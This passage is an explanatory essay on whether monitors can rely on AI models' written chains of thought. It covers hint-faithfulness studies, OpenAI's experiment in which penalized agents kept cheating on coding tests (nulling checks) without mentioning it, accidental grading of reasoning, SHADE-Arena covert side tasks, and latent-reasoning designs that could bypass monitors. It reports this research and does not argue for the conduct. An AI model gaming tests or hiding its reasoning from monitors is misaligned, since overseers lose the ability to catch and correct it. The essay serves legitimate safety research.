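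The 11.8% with no mention anywhere probably understates how often the reasoning fails to reveal the hint's influence. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but it also counts a passing mention as an acknowledgment, and some of the keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", are common words. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the search found hint-related words in all but 2.4% of cases. In an earlier study of the same responses, Young had a language model judge the full chain of thought, and it rated only 53.9% of the responses with that kind of hint faithful. Reading the reasoning still reveals far more than reading the answer alone, but how much more depends on what counts as an acknowledgment.

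### When the work has to go through the text

When the written steps omit something that influenced the answer, they may be a rationalization of an answer the network reached before it wrote anything, or they may be the computation that produced the answer, with only that influence missing.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread across many vectors, and any written account of it has to leave things out. They applied other faithfulness tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test on multi-step reasoning questions. In some models, more than half of these chains of thought passed. This is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a monitor detect the influence that was left out.

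A second reply is that the hints are too easy. A model can process "the answer is (A)" in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. Harmful behavior that requires a lot of work should still show up in the text, by the argument from necessity.

METR tested this by making the clues harder. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 difficult math problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing was hopeless. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta, leaving 8 inches. A second email explains that adding 4 to the original length, 11 inches, gives the target answer, 15.

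For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing any reasoning. If it managed this at most 1% of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought. Every model could decode the three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's experiment without reasoning at least 99% of the time.

METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with clues that required a chain of thought. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps in working out the clue nor mentioned using it, and it wasn't certain about those three. Anthropic's standard is stricter, and the model from the dream example would fail it. By that standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues.

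METR also built a detector from OpenAI's o3. METR gave it the math problem and the model's output, including its reasoning, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. The detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. It also identified 99% of the runs with clues that the models could decode at a glance. Even when a model didn't mention the clue, the text usually showed that it hadn't really solved the problem.

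The conditions favored the detector, however. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an odd prompt that pushed models to use them. The runs with and without clues also used different problems, because one group had to be too hard for the model and the other had to be solvable. The detector may have picked up on differences that wouldn't exist in practice. A false-alarm rate of 3.8% would also be far too high if misbehavior were rare.

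A month earlier, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They attributed the earlier failures to tasks that didn't require a chain of thought, where the text could be a rationalization. They then tested whether models could hide their reasoning about a topic when the task required writing it out, and monitors caught the models almost every time. METR points out that Emmons and colleagues had ordinary models reason between special markers, whereas METR studied models trained to reason. Getting similar results from both kinds of model strengthens the argument.

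METR concludes from this that developers can often make bad behavior hard enough that a model has to reason about it in writing, even if they can't make it impossible. For example, a model may be able to lie in a single forward pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, the copies have to make their lies match, which takes more planning.

### Necessary reasoning with a missing cause

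*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a chain of thought can leave out what a monitor is looking for, even when the model has to write one.

Their main example is a set of thyroid cases in which a model must choose among ten conditions using 22 facts, such as the patient's age, sex and laboratory results. They considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the text couldn't be a rationalization of an answer the model already had.

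To find out whether a fact mattered, the researchers deleted the sentence that contained it, generated up to 2,000 new chains of thought, and compared how often the model was right with and without the sentence. As in OpenAI's intervention tests, the difference gives a minimum for the share of correct diagnoses that the fact influenced.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that share was at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The chains of thought almost never gave either one as a reason for the diagnosis. The judge didn't count a mention alone, because models often begin by repeating all the patient's details. On a second medical dataset, the reasoning also often left out the influence of age and sex.

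Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the model did the hard reasoning in writing and then took the patient's sex into account in one last forward pass, as a defender of the necessity argument might claim. They took chains of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and stopped each one where the model settled on its answer. They froze the text and the vectors the network had computed for it, added the patient's sex to the prompt, and had the model answer immediately. Adding it this late produced only about 7% of its full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of its influence had therefore come through the written reasoning, where it did not appear as a reason.

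On this basis they replace the simple division into necessary and unnecessary chains of thought with four levels:

| What the model needs to write for | Example: the role of a patient's age | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model can make the diagnosis at once | Frequent omissions, as with easy hints |
| Reaching the answer | The model must convert laboratory values first, but can then take age into account in one pass | Omissions |
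| Using the factor | Age tilts many steps of the reasoning slightly | Omissions |
| A long run of steps about the factor | The model has to reason about age at length | Monitors caught nearly everything in what were probably tests of this kind |

The last row refers to Google DeepMind's experiments. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable in these cases if the sequence of steps is long enough, training hasn't put pressure on the written reasoning, and the model has little control over that reasoning. METR's hardest clues probably belong in the same row.

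The study tested only harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters. The model may have used the patient's sex without singling it out, for example by applying different normal ranges for men and women, as a doctor might. The score also doesn't penalize false claims of influence, so a model that listed every fact as a reason would get full marks.

But the same omission would matter a great deal if a model were screening job applicants. METR had itself named bias in reviewing résumés as something a chain of thought might not reveal. Some reward hacking requires extended reasoning, and some doesn't. Bürger and colleagues describe a model that has to reason at length to understand a coding task but needs no further reasoning to hard-code the expected test results. The attack on Hugging Face took days of planning, and the agents wrote a lot of it down. A monitor is therefore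 more reliable at catching elaborate plans than simple shortcuts or a slight bias that runs through thousands of judgments.

### Whether the text is reasoning at all

Faithfulness researchers mostly assume that a model's chain of thought is an account of its reasoning, and ask how accurate it is. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, rejects that assumption. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues accept that writing tokens before an answer makes models more accurate, but deny that people can rely on what those tokens appear to mean. They think phrases such as "wait" and "aha" may simply imitate human text.

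Their best evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also saw a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored each maze, and learned to write such a log before giving the path. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze with the log from a different maze.

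| Training data | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | no logs |
| Correct logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Logs from other mazes | 83.3% | 0.0% |

The models that wrote irrelevant logs did slightly better than those that wrote correct ones. On a different, cave-like family of mazes, the advantage was much larger, 95.4% to 62.1% in one comparison. When only some of the training logs were wrong, accuracy dipped, which suggests that a consistent pattern helped the models more than a meaningful one.

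Reinforcement learning on correct answers didn't reliably make the logs more accurate. In one model trained on correct logs, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that had a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model, that second share stayed at about 98%.

A log of the wrong maze contains no information about the one the model has to solve, so the useful computation must have happened elsewhere, in the network's vectors or while the model wrote out the path. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens act like extra prompt text that makes a correct answer more likely, even if it means nothing to people. They also cite their own study, in which participants who saw a model's reasoning became more willing to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

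These experiments show that text can help a model even when it is meaningless, but they are weaker evidence that the text of leading models is meaningless. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and had never seen human language, whereas a reasoning model has already learned how words are ordinarily used before it is trained to reason. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results with a pretrained model of 8 billion parameters, but only after training it on the logs, including the irrelevant ones.

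Sound steps and right answers go together far more often in work by stronger models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 130 contained no false step. The other 24 reached the right answer despite a faulty argument, which supports part of the critics' case. AI monitors given the correct answer showed no sign of finding those faults better than monitors without it. However, the models wrote these numbered solutions for a reader, and their raw reasoning may well be messier.

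OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiment with edited reasoning is also evidence against the critics. The edits affected covert actions, which would be hard to explain if the words were filler.

Kambhampati and colleagues allow that the text may sometimes correspond to reasoning, but they argue that the match may be accidental and that nobody should use the text to decide whether to trust an answer. They exclude tool calls from this argument, since those have to mean something outside the model. Safety monitoring can still work despite most of these objections, because a monitor can catch a plan revealed in the text even if the derivation is invalid. METR's detector and the Hugging Face transcripts suggest that the text often does reveal one. But a monitor that clears a run because the reasoning looks sensible is relying on the text in the way Kambhampati and colleagues warn against.

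The two sides disagree more sharply about what to do next. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers train the intermediate tokens purely for accuracy, even if they stopped resembling language, and check the answers by other means. That works when a program can verify the answer, as with a maze, but less well when an agent's finished code may contain a deliberate flaw and people want to know what the agent intended. Kambhampati and colleagues also expect further outcome-based training to gradually remove whatever readability remains, and many researchers who rely on monitoring worry about the same thing.

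## How training can teach a model to hide its reasoning

After finding plans to cheat in a model's reasoning, a developer's obvious next step is to penalize the model during training when a monitor flags such plans. Bowen Baker and five colleagues tried this and reported the results in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025).

### Penalizing "bad thoughts"

The agent in the study was a model still in training, in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. For each programming task, it received a partly finished code repository and instructions to make all the tests pass. It alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. GPT-4o served as the monitor, with only a simple prompt.

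During the run, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the training environments. Each time, the hacking rate rose sharply, then fell sharply once the team noticed and patched the bug. The researchers compared two versions of the monitor on these hacks, one that saw only the agent's actions and one that also saw its reasoning. The version that saw the reasoning caught far more hacks, and it missed almost none of those the action-only version caught.

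The researchers then trained an agent that received a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. It cheated less than an agent trained without this penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But it still learned to cheat, and the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained.

In one transcript, the agent trained without the penalty wrote that it could skip every test by adding a certain function to a configuration file, and then did so. In another, the agent trained with the penalty began "Nothing problematic here" and worked through several possible causes of a failing test. It mentioned in passing that the test might be adapted to the program's behavior, then replaced the test's only check with a line that does nothing.

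Anyone who looked at that edit would have seen the problem, but the monitor missed it because OpenAI had deliberately shown it only the reasoning, to study the effect of grading that text alone. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove the evidence that made the reasoning worth reading, but because of this setup it doesn't show that a penalized agent can fool a monitor with full access to its actions. Evidence from the reasoning matters most when the actions are hard to judge, as with a subtle flaw in thousands of lines of code.

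### Why the cheating survives the penalty

DeepSeek's advantage formula can show how this happens. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, but a flag from the monitor cancels the reward. Three attempts fail honestly, one succeeds honestly, three cheat and state the plan in the reasoning, and one cheats without stating it.

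| Kind of attempt | Number | Advantage without the monitor | Advantage with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails the tests | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |
| Honest, passes the tests | 1 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Cheats and states the plan | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Cheats without stating the plan | 1 | +0.77 | +1.73 |

Without the monitor, training encourages all five attempts that pass. Adding the monitor discourages open cheating, but it also makes training encourage honest solutions and silent cheating more than twice as strongly. The formula gives both the same advantage because both passed the tests and neither was flagged. This fits OpenAI's result, in which honest solutions increased and cheating survived in a form the monitor missed. If the task were too hard to solve honestly, only the silent cheating attempt would have a positive advantage.

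An agent can learn to hide its reasoning without planning to deceive anyone. Its attempts vary at random, and in some it happens to cheat without mentioning it. Training makes those attempts more common because they avoid the penalty, which applies to the wording, and still earn the reward for passing the tests.

A model can more easily leave its reasoning out of the text when the cheat requires little thinking, and disabling one test requires almost none. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so, and a penalty of this kind probably changes the propensity more. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* likewise argues that such training is likely to suppress reasoning the model didn't need to write down. If so, simple cheats and stray admissions would disappear from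 the text first, and a plan as long as the attack on Hugging Face would be much harder to leave out. Nobody has shown that this would still hold under much heavier training pressure.

OpenAI advised developers against strong pressure on the reasoning, not all pressure, and reported that light pressure can produce models that are both more capable and better aligned. It is hard to tell when light pressure has become too strong, because the number of flags falls both when a model stops cheating and when it only stops mentioning the cheating. To distinguish the two, the developer needs another way to count the cheating. OpenAI had one in its experiment, but a developer may not have one for behavior that it can find only by reading the reasoning.

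### Pressure that arrives through the answer

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes two mechanisms by which rewards on a model's visible output also change its reasoning, an effect that Marks and colleagues call feedback spillover.

Conditional spillover happens because the answer depends on the reasoning. Suppose a grader reads only final answers and takes away one point when an answer admits to a shortcut. Suppose also that the answer admits it 60% of the time when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Attempts that mention the shortcut in their reasoning then lose 0.6 points on average, and the others lose 0.05. Training adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt, so it makes candid reasoning less likely along with the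 admission, even though the grader never saw the reasoning.

Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that has learned to avoid certain statements in its answers may also start avoiding them in its reasoning, even if candid reasoning had no effect on the answer's score.

Models are commonly trained to give answers that human raters like, so this pressure may be widespread. Korbak and colleagues give the example of optimizing answers to satisfy a preference model, a network that predicts which outputs people will like. This could put some pressure on the reasoning that leads to those answers. They add that the pressure can also be indirect. If human raters can see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings, and a preference model trained on those ratings can pass that influence on even if it never reads any reasoning.

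Models can also inherit habits from earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company trains each new model early on with transcripts from older ones, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic considers this the main indirect incentive it knows of for reasoning to look a particular way. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous ones, so damage to one model's reasoning could carry over to later models.

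Estimates of how much these indirect routes matter rest mostly on expert guesswork rather than measurement. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, suspects that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that spillover is a main cause. He notes that Anthropic's models don't sharply separate the chain of thought from the answer and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. The roadmap also leaves open whether indirect pressure could lead a model to encode its reasoning, which would be a more serious loss than a few missing admissions.

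### Reasoning graded by accident

Even direct grading of the chain of thought has turned out to be hard to avoid. In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (complete attempts at a training task). The error affected only office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning was passed to a preference model, so part of Mythos Preview's reward depended on how its reasoning looked. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

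Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents of this kind. In the first, Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to grading, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so. Later, a separate error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, most of them near the end of training.

Later figures, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes from the company's August 2026 report, extend the list to newer models:

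| Model | Estimated share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |

thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, describes these as lower bounds. Anthropic itself wrote that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposure, only to discover more.

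It is harder to establish whether the exposure did any harm. In April Anthropic said it didn't know if the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being noticed, Mythos Preview's success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes. By August, according to thezvi's paraphrase, the company believed that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The evidence doesn't prove that the exposure was responsible, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might be better at keeping secrets anyway.

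Another of Anthropic's tests was more reassuring. When the researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it wasn't storing information in the exact wording. But this test only looks for hidden codes. Grading is more likely to make a model leave things out of its reasoning, and a paraphrase would leave them out too.

In its risk assessment, Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on the model's written reasoning. It says that monitoring this text is not generally a reliable way to detect an attempt to do harm. It makes the weaker claim that the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic that doesn't appear legibly in its reasoning. Later work by Bürger and colleagues on medical diagnosis casts doubt on even that claim, at least for small influences, since a patient's sex affected the answer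 mostly through written steps that never gave sex as a reason.

OpenAI made its own disclosure soon afterward. It had built an automated system to search past training runs for cases where reasoning had been graded, and found some in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. Before the disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly preventing this kind of mistake, though neither outsiders nor the company had been in a position to know whether it had.

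Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence that the grading did little damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards they gave. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it graded reasoning on purpose in experiments to see how much grading it takes to change the text. All but one of these experiments exposed more attempts to grading than any released model's training had, without causing the changes OpenAI was looking for.

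The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 of every million attempts overall, and the grader had penalized it each time. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the wish without changing its monitorability score, which depends on much more common behavior. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

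In that scenario, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a damaging action if the model attempted one, because the rest of the text would be unchanged. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad aims, and the chance to correct them before training the next model on its outputs.

Frontier training runs are so large that even weak pressure on the reasoning is hard to dismiss. OpenAI doesn't publish how much reinforcement learning it does. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case a grader influenced by the reasoning in 1% of the cases it scored would have affected up to 1.5 billion tokens. Few published experiments on hidden reasoning involve that much training. The reviewer found OpenAI's case reasonable if the undisclosed details are assumed to be favorable, but not at all convincing if the company is assumed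 to have chosen its evidence selectively.

The larger errors should have been fairly easy to find. Redwood Research suggested that someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If an error affects 8% of episodes, this check would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. It would catch an error that affects 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time, so finding smaller errors requires an automated test, such as changing only the reasoning in a transcript and seeing whether the reward changes. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

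### Whether a model can hide its reasoning on request

In the cases so far, the model learned to leave things out because training favored attempts that did. A capable model might also deliberately reshape its reasoning when it knows someone is reading it. Researchers can't easily test this with a model that has its own reasons to hide something, so they test a simpler skill, CoT controllability. This is a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on instruction while still solving the task.

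OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks drawn from established tests of science, general knowledge, tool use and programming. Each task pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase, add a given word to every sentence or avoid certain words. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

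The 13 models tested did very badly, and frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often included remarks that they were failing to comply, yet they kept failing, so the low scores weren't due to misunderstood instructions. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

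In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds. Control fell when models reasoned for longer.

Controllability also fell with reinforcement learning. OpenAI tracked an open model with 7 billion parameters as it trained on mathematics and found that its controllability score dropped by more than a factor of ten. The company says it doesn't understand why controllability is so low. One possibility is that training rewards correct answers but not obeying instructions about how to reason, so it strengthens whatever style of reasoning works while the model's ability to follow those instructions weakens.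 If so, a developer could unintentionally reverse the trend by rewarding models for following such instructions.

Low scores make deliberate concealment less likely for now, but the test is indirect. A model that fails to write in lowercase, which requires attention to every word, might still manage to hide a motive, which may require leaving out only one sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that the test covers a narrow set of skills and could overstate or understate what models can do. It treats the score as an early warning and reports it in system cards, so it is important to track how the score changes in later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

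A model's poor control over its reasoning also doesn't protect that reasoning from the effects of a penalty during training. Nobody instructed the agent in the 2025 experiment to hide anything, but its training favored reasoning that did. Questions about both control and training pressure arose with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI chose it as the first model whose controllability it would report, and in the same announcement repeated its commitment not to put direct pressure on frontier models' reasoning. OpenAI later discovered that graders had been reading the model's reasoning during part of its training.

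### When reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier to monitor

None of this means that reinforcement learning itself damages the reasoning. In OpenAI's two large runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. In February 2026, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju examined this early rise more closely in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks with answers that a program can check, and rewarded only correct answers and proper format. Both models had already learned to write long chains of thought, so the experiment measured how further training affected existing reasoning.

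The researchers trained separate versions on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, where the model has to satisfy stated constraints. They also trained versions on mixtures of these. Throughout training, a larger open model acted as monitor, mostly in tests of whether it could tell from the reasoning that a hint had changed the answer. The table gives the gains in g-mean², averaged over the two models:

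| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

On average, every kind of data made the models easier to monitor early in training, and most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. The first column somewhat overstates this gain because it reports the best result within those steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. But training the larger model on science made it slightly harder to monitor on science questions, and much harder on code and in a test for sandbagging.

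Instruction-following data helped even when it was added late. The researchers took models trained for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and trained them for 600 more on instruction following alone. The larger model's score peaked at 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the version trained without that data. The smaller model's peaked at 0.57, compared with 0.42. The models given the extra steps had trained for longer than the ones they were compared with, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

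Improvement at the tasks was only weakly related to improvement in monitorability, and the relationship was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. Very hard training problems brought almost no gain in monitorability compared with moderately hard ones, perhaps because a model learns little from problems it seldom solves. Allowing longer reasoning during training also seemed to reduce the gain, even where it improved performance. This is a little surprising, since OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

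Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to two changes during training. The models' responses became less varied, and the models paid more attention to the prompt. The second change would make a model more likely to mention a hint, because the hint is in the prompt. But the researchers found no sign that answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning, and in many cases the models that were easiest to monitor paid less attention to their reasoning when they answered. A higher score on these tests may therefore be weak evidence that a model would reveal a motive that came from its training and appeared nowhere in the prompt.

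The results are compatible with OpenAI's 2025 experiment because the two studies used different rewards. Xiong and colleagues' graders checked only answers and format, so candid reasoning did not lower the model's reward, whereas OpenAI's monitor penalized it. The study used small models and at most 1,200 training steps, far from the scale at which spillover or rare penalties would matter most. Still, it suggests that the choice of training data can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone grading the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that substantially restores monitorability after direct pressure has damaged it.

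## Compressed and latent reasoning

A model trained with a penalty on bad thoughts, or with an error in the reward code, still reasons at length in words, though something may be missing. Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten this reasoning. Each token takes a forward pass, which costs money and keeps the user waiting, so a model that needs 500 tokens where its predecessor needed 5,000 is much cheaper to run. Some researchers hope to save more through latent reasoning, in which a model works through several steps in its internal vectors instead of in words.

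The designs differ in how much text they leave for a monitor to read. Some models still write ordinary sentences but fewer of them, while others write nothing before the answer.

### Shorter text and stranger wording

The simplest way to shorten reasoning is to penalize its length during training. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point, minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model makes four correct attempts at a problem, using 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. The rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which DeepSeek's advantage formula turns into +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Since all four answers are correct, the model learns only to be brief from this problem. Without the penalty, all four attempts would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from it.

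Reducing the penalty to 0.001 points per 1,000 tokens doesn't help, because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation and so gives the same four advantages. On tasks where the model always succeeds, even a tiny penalty therefore pushes it toward shorter outputs as strongly as a large one.

Such pressure discourages text the answer doesn't need, which usually includes remarks about the model's motives. In practice, this may make models only slightly harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that small models mostly stayed as easy to monitor after learning to reason in fewer tokens, except in some cases of heavy compression. The number of layers also limits compression. Researchers have trained models to fold several written steps into one forward pass, but as Sheffield and colleagues note, this doesn't make the pass any deeper. Once a 100-layer model has used all its layers,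 it has to write something down to continue reasoning.

Training on outcomes can change the wording of a model's reasoning as well as its length. R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese mid-thought, which a bilingual reader or a translating monitor can mostly follow. Some other reasoning from 2025 is harder to understand. In OpenAI and Apollo Research's study of scheming, o3's raw reasoning repeated words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in places where their ordinary meanings didn't fit.

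These words may be a private shorthand or a meaningless habit. Outcome-based training reinforces every token of a successful attempt, so such a habit can spread if it happens to appear in attempts that succeed. Jose studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Except for the Claude models, they sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions, where a model most needs to write out its steps.

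Jose's evidence on whether the odd text helps the model is mixed. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts contained something useful. But across repeated attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to be right. Both results make sense if the illegible parts mix useful steps with noise. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the strange words have a hidden meaning, since Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models benefited even from logs of the wrong maze. Anthropic also found no hidden code in Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics when it ran a paraphrase test.

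Researchers can still work on garbled text. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that reasoning will be easier to keep legible in models that have to write it out than in models that can reason at length without writing.

### Running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model, also known as a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens.

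Geiping and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), built such a model with 3.5 billion parameters. It produces a token in four stages:

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into vectors.
2. A middle block of four layers starts from a state of random numbers, combines it with those vectors and computes a new state.
3. The block runs again on the new state, as many times as the user chooses.
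4. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The software then picks a token as usual and moves on to the next position. With 32 loops, the average in training, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. The number of loops varied at random during training, so the model can run with more or fewer, and the researchers tried up to 64.

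Later models have mostly looped through their layers fewer times. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, and one version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Ouro's project page, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), presents looping as a way to build reasoning into pretraining rather than leave it all to a written chain of thought.

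Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights, but it doesn't save computation over an ordinary model of the same depth. As Raschka explains, running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. The model also has to store separate vectors for each loop, so that later tokens can attend to them. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing these vectors between the two loops, which halved the storage for them but made the model perform worse.

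Some designs give different tokens different numbers of loops. In the Universal Transformer (2018), a small trained function produces a stopping probability for each token after each loop, and the model stops updating that token once the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a router to set the number of loops for each token. A monitor could in principle see which tokens got more loops, but the loop counts wouldn't show what the model was computing.

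For a monitor, looping a model's layers is much like adding more layers. The model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, and it still has to turn its most processed results into tokens before they can return to the bottom layer. Raschka points out in a separate note on Astra that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning.

Geiping and colleagues also proposed a more troubling variant, in which different loops share their stored vectors. The first loop at a new token could then read what the last loop computed at the previous token. Sheffield and colleagues note that this could let a chain of hidden steps grow with every token without any of its results appearing in the text.

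### A hidden channel beside the text

Other designs create a path of this kind on purpose. An ordinary transformer uses its last layer's vector to choose a token and then discards the vector. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) feed the vector back into the network along with the token. They first transform the vector and multiply each of its numbers by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a forward pass.

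Their models had 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. In some tests they also wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if the vectors replaced some of the written reasoning.

The output still looks like normal text, which could mislead a reader. A model can carry a conclusion from the top layer back to the bottom without stating it, while outputting a harmless token. Wang and colleagues point out that their design doesn't increase the total number of serial steps in generating an answer. But it allows the chain of steps to run entirely through vectors, whereas in an ordinary transformer the chain has to pass through a token after every forward pass.

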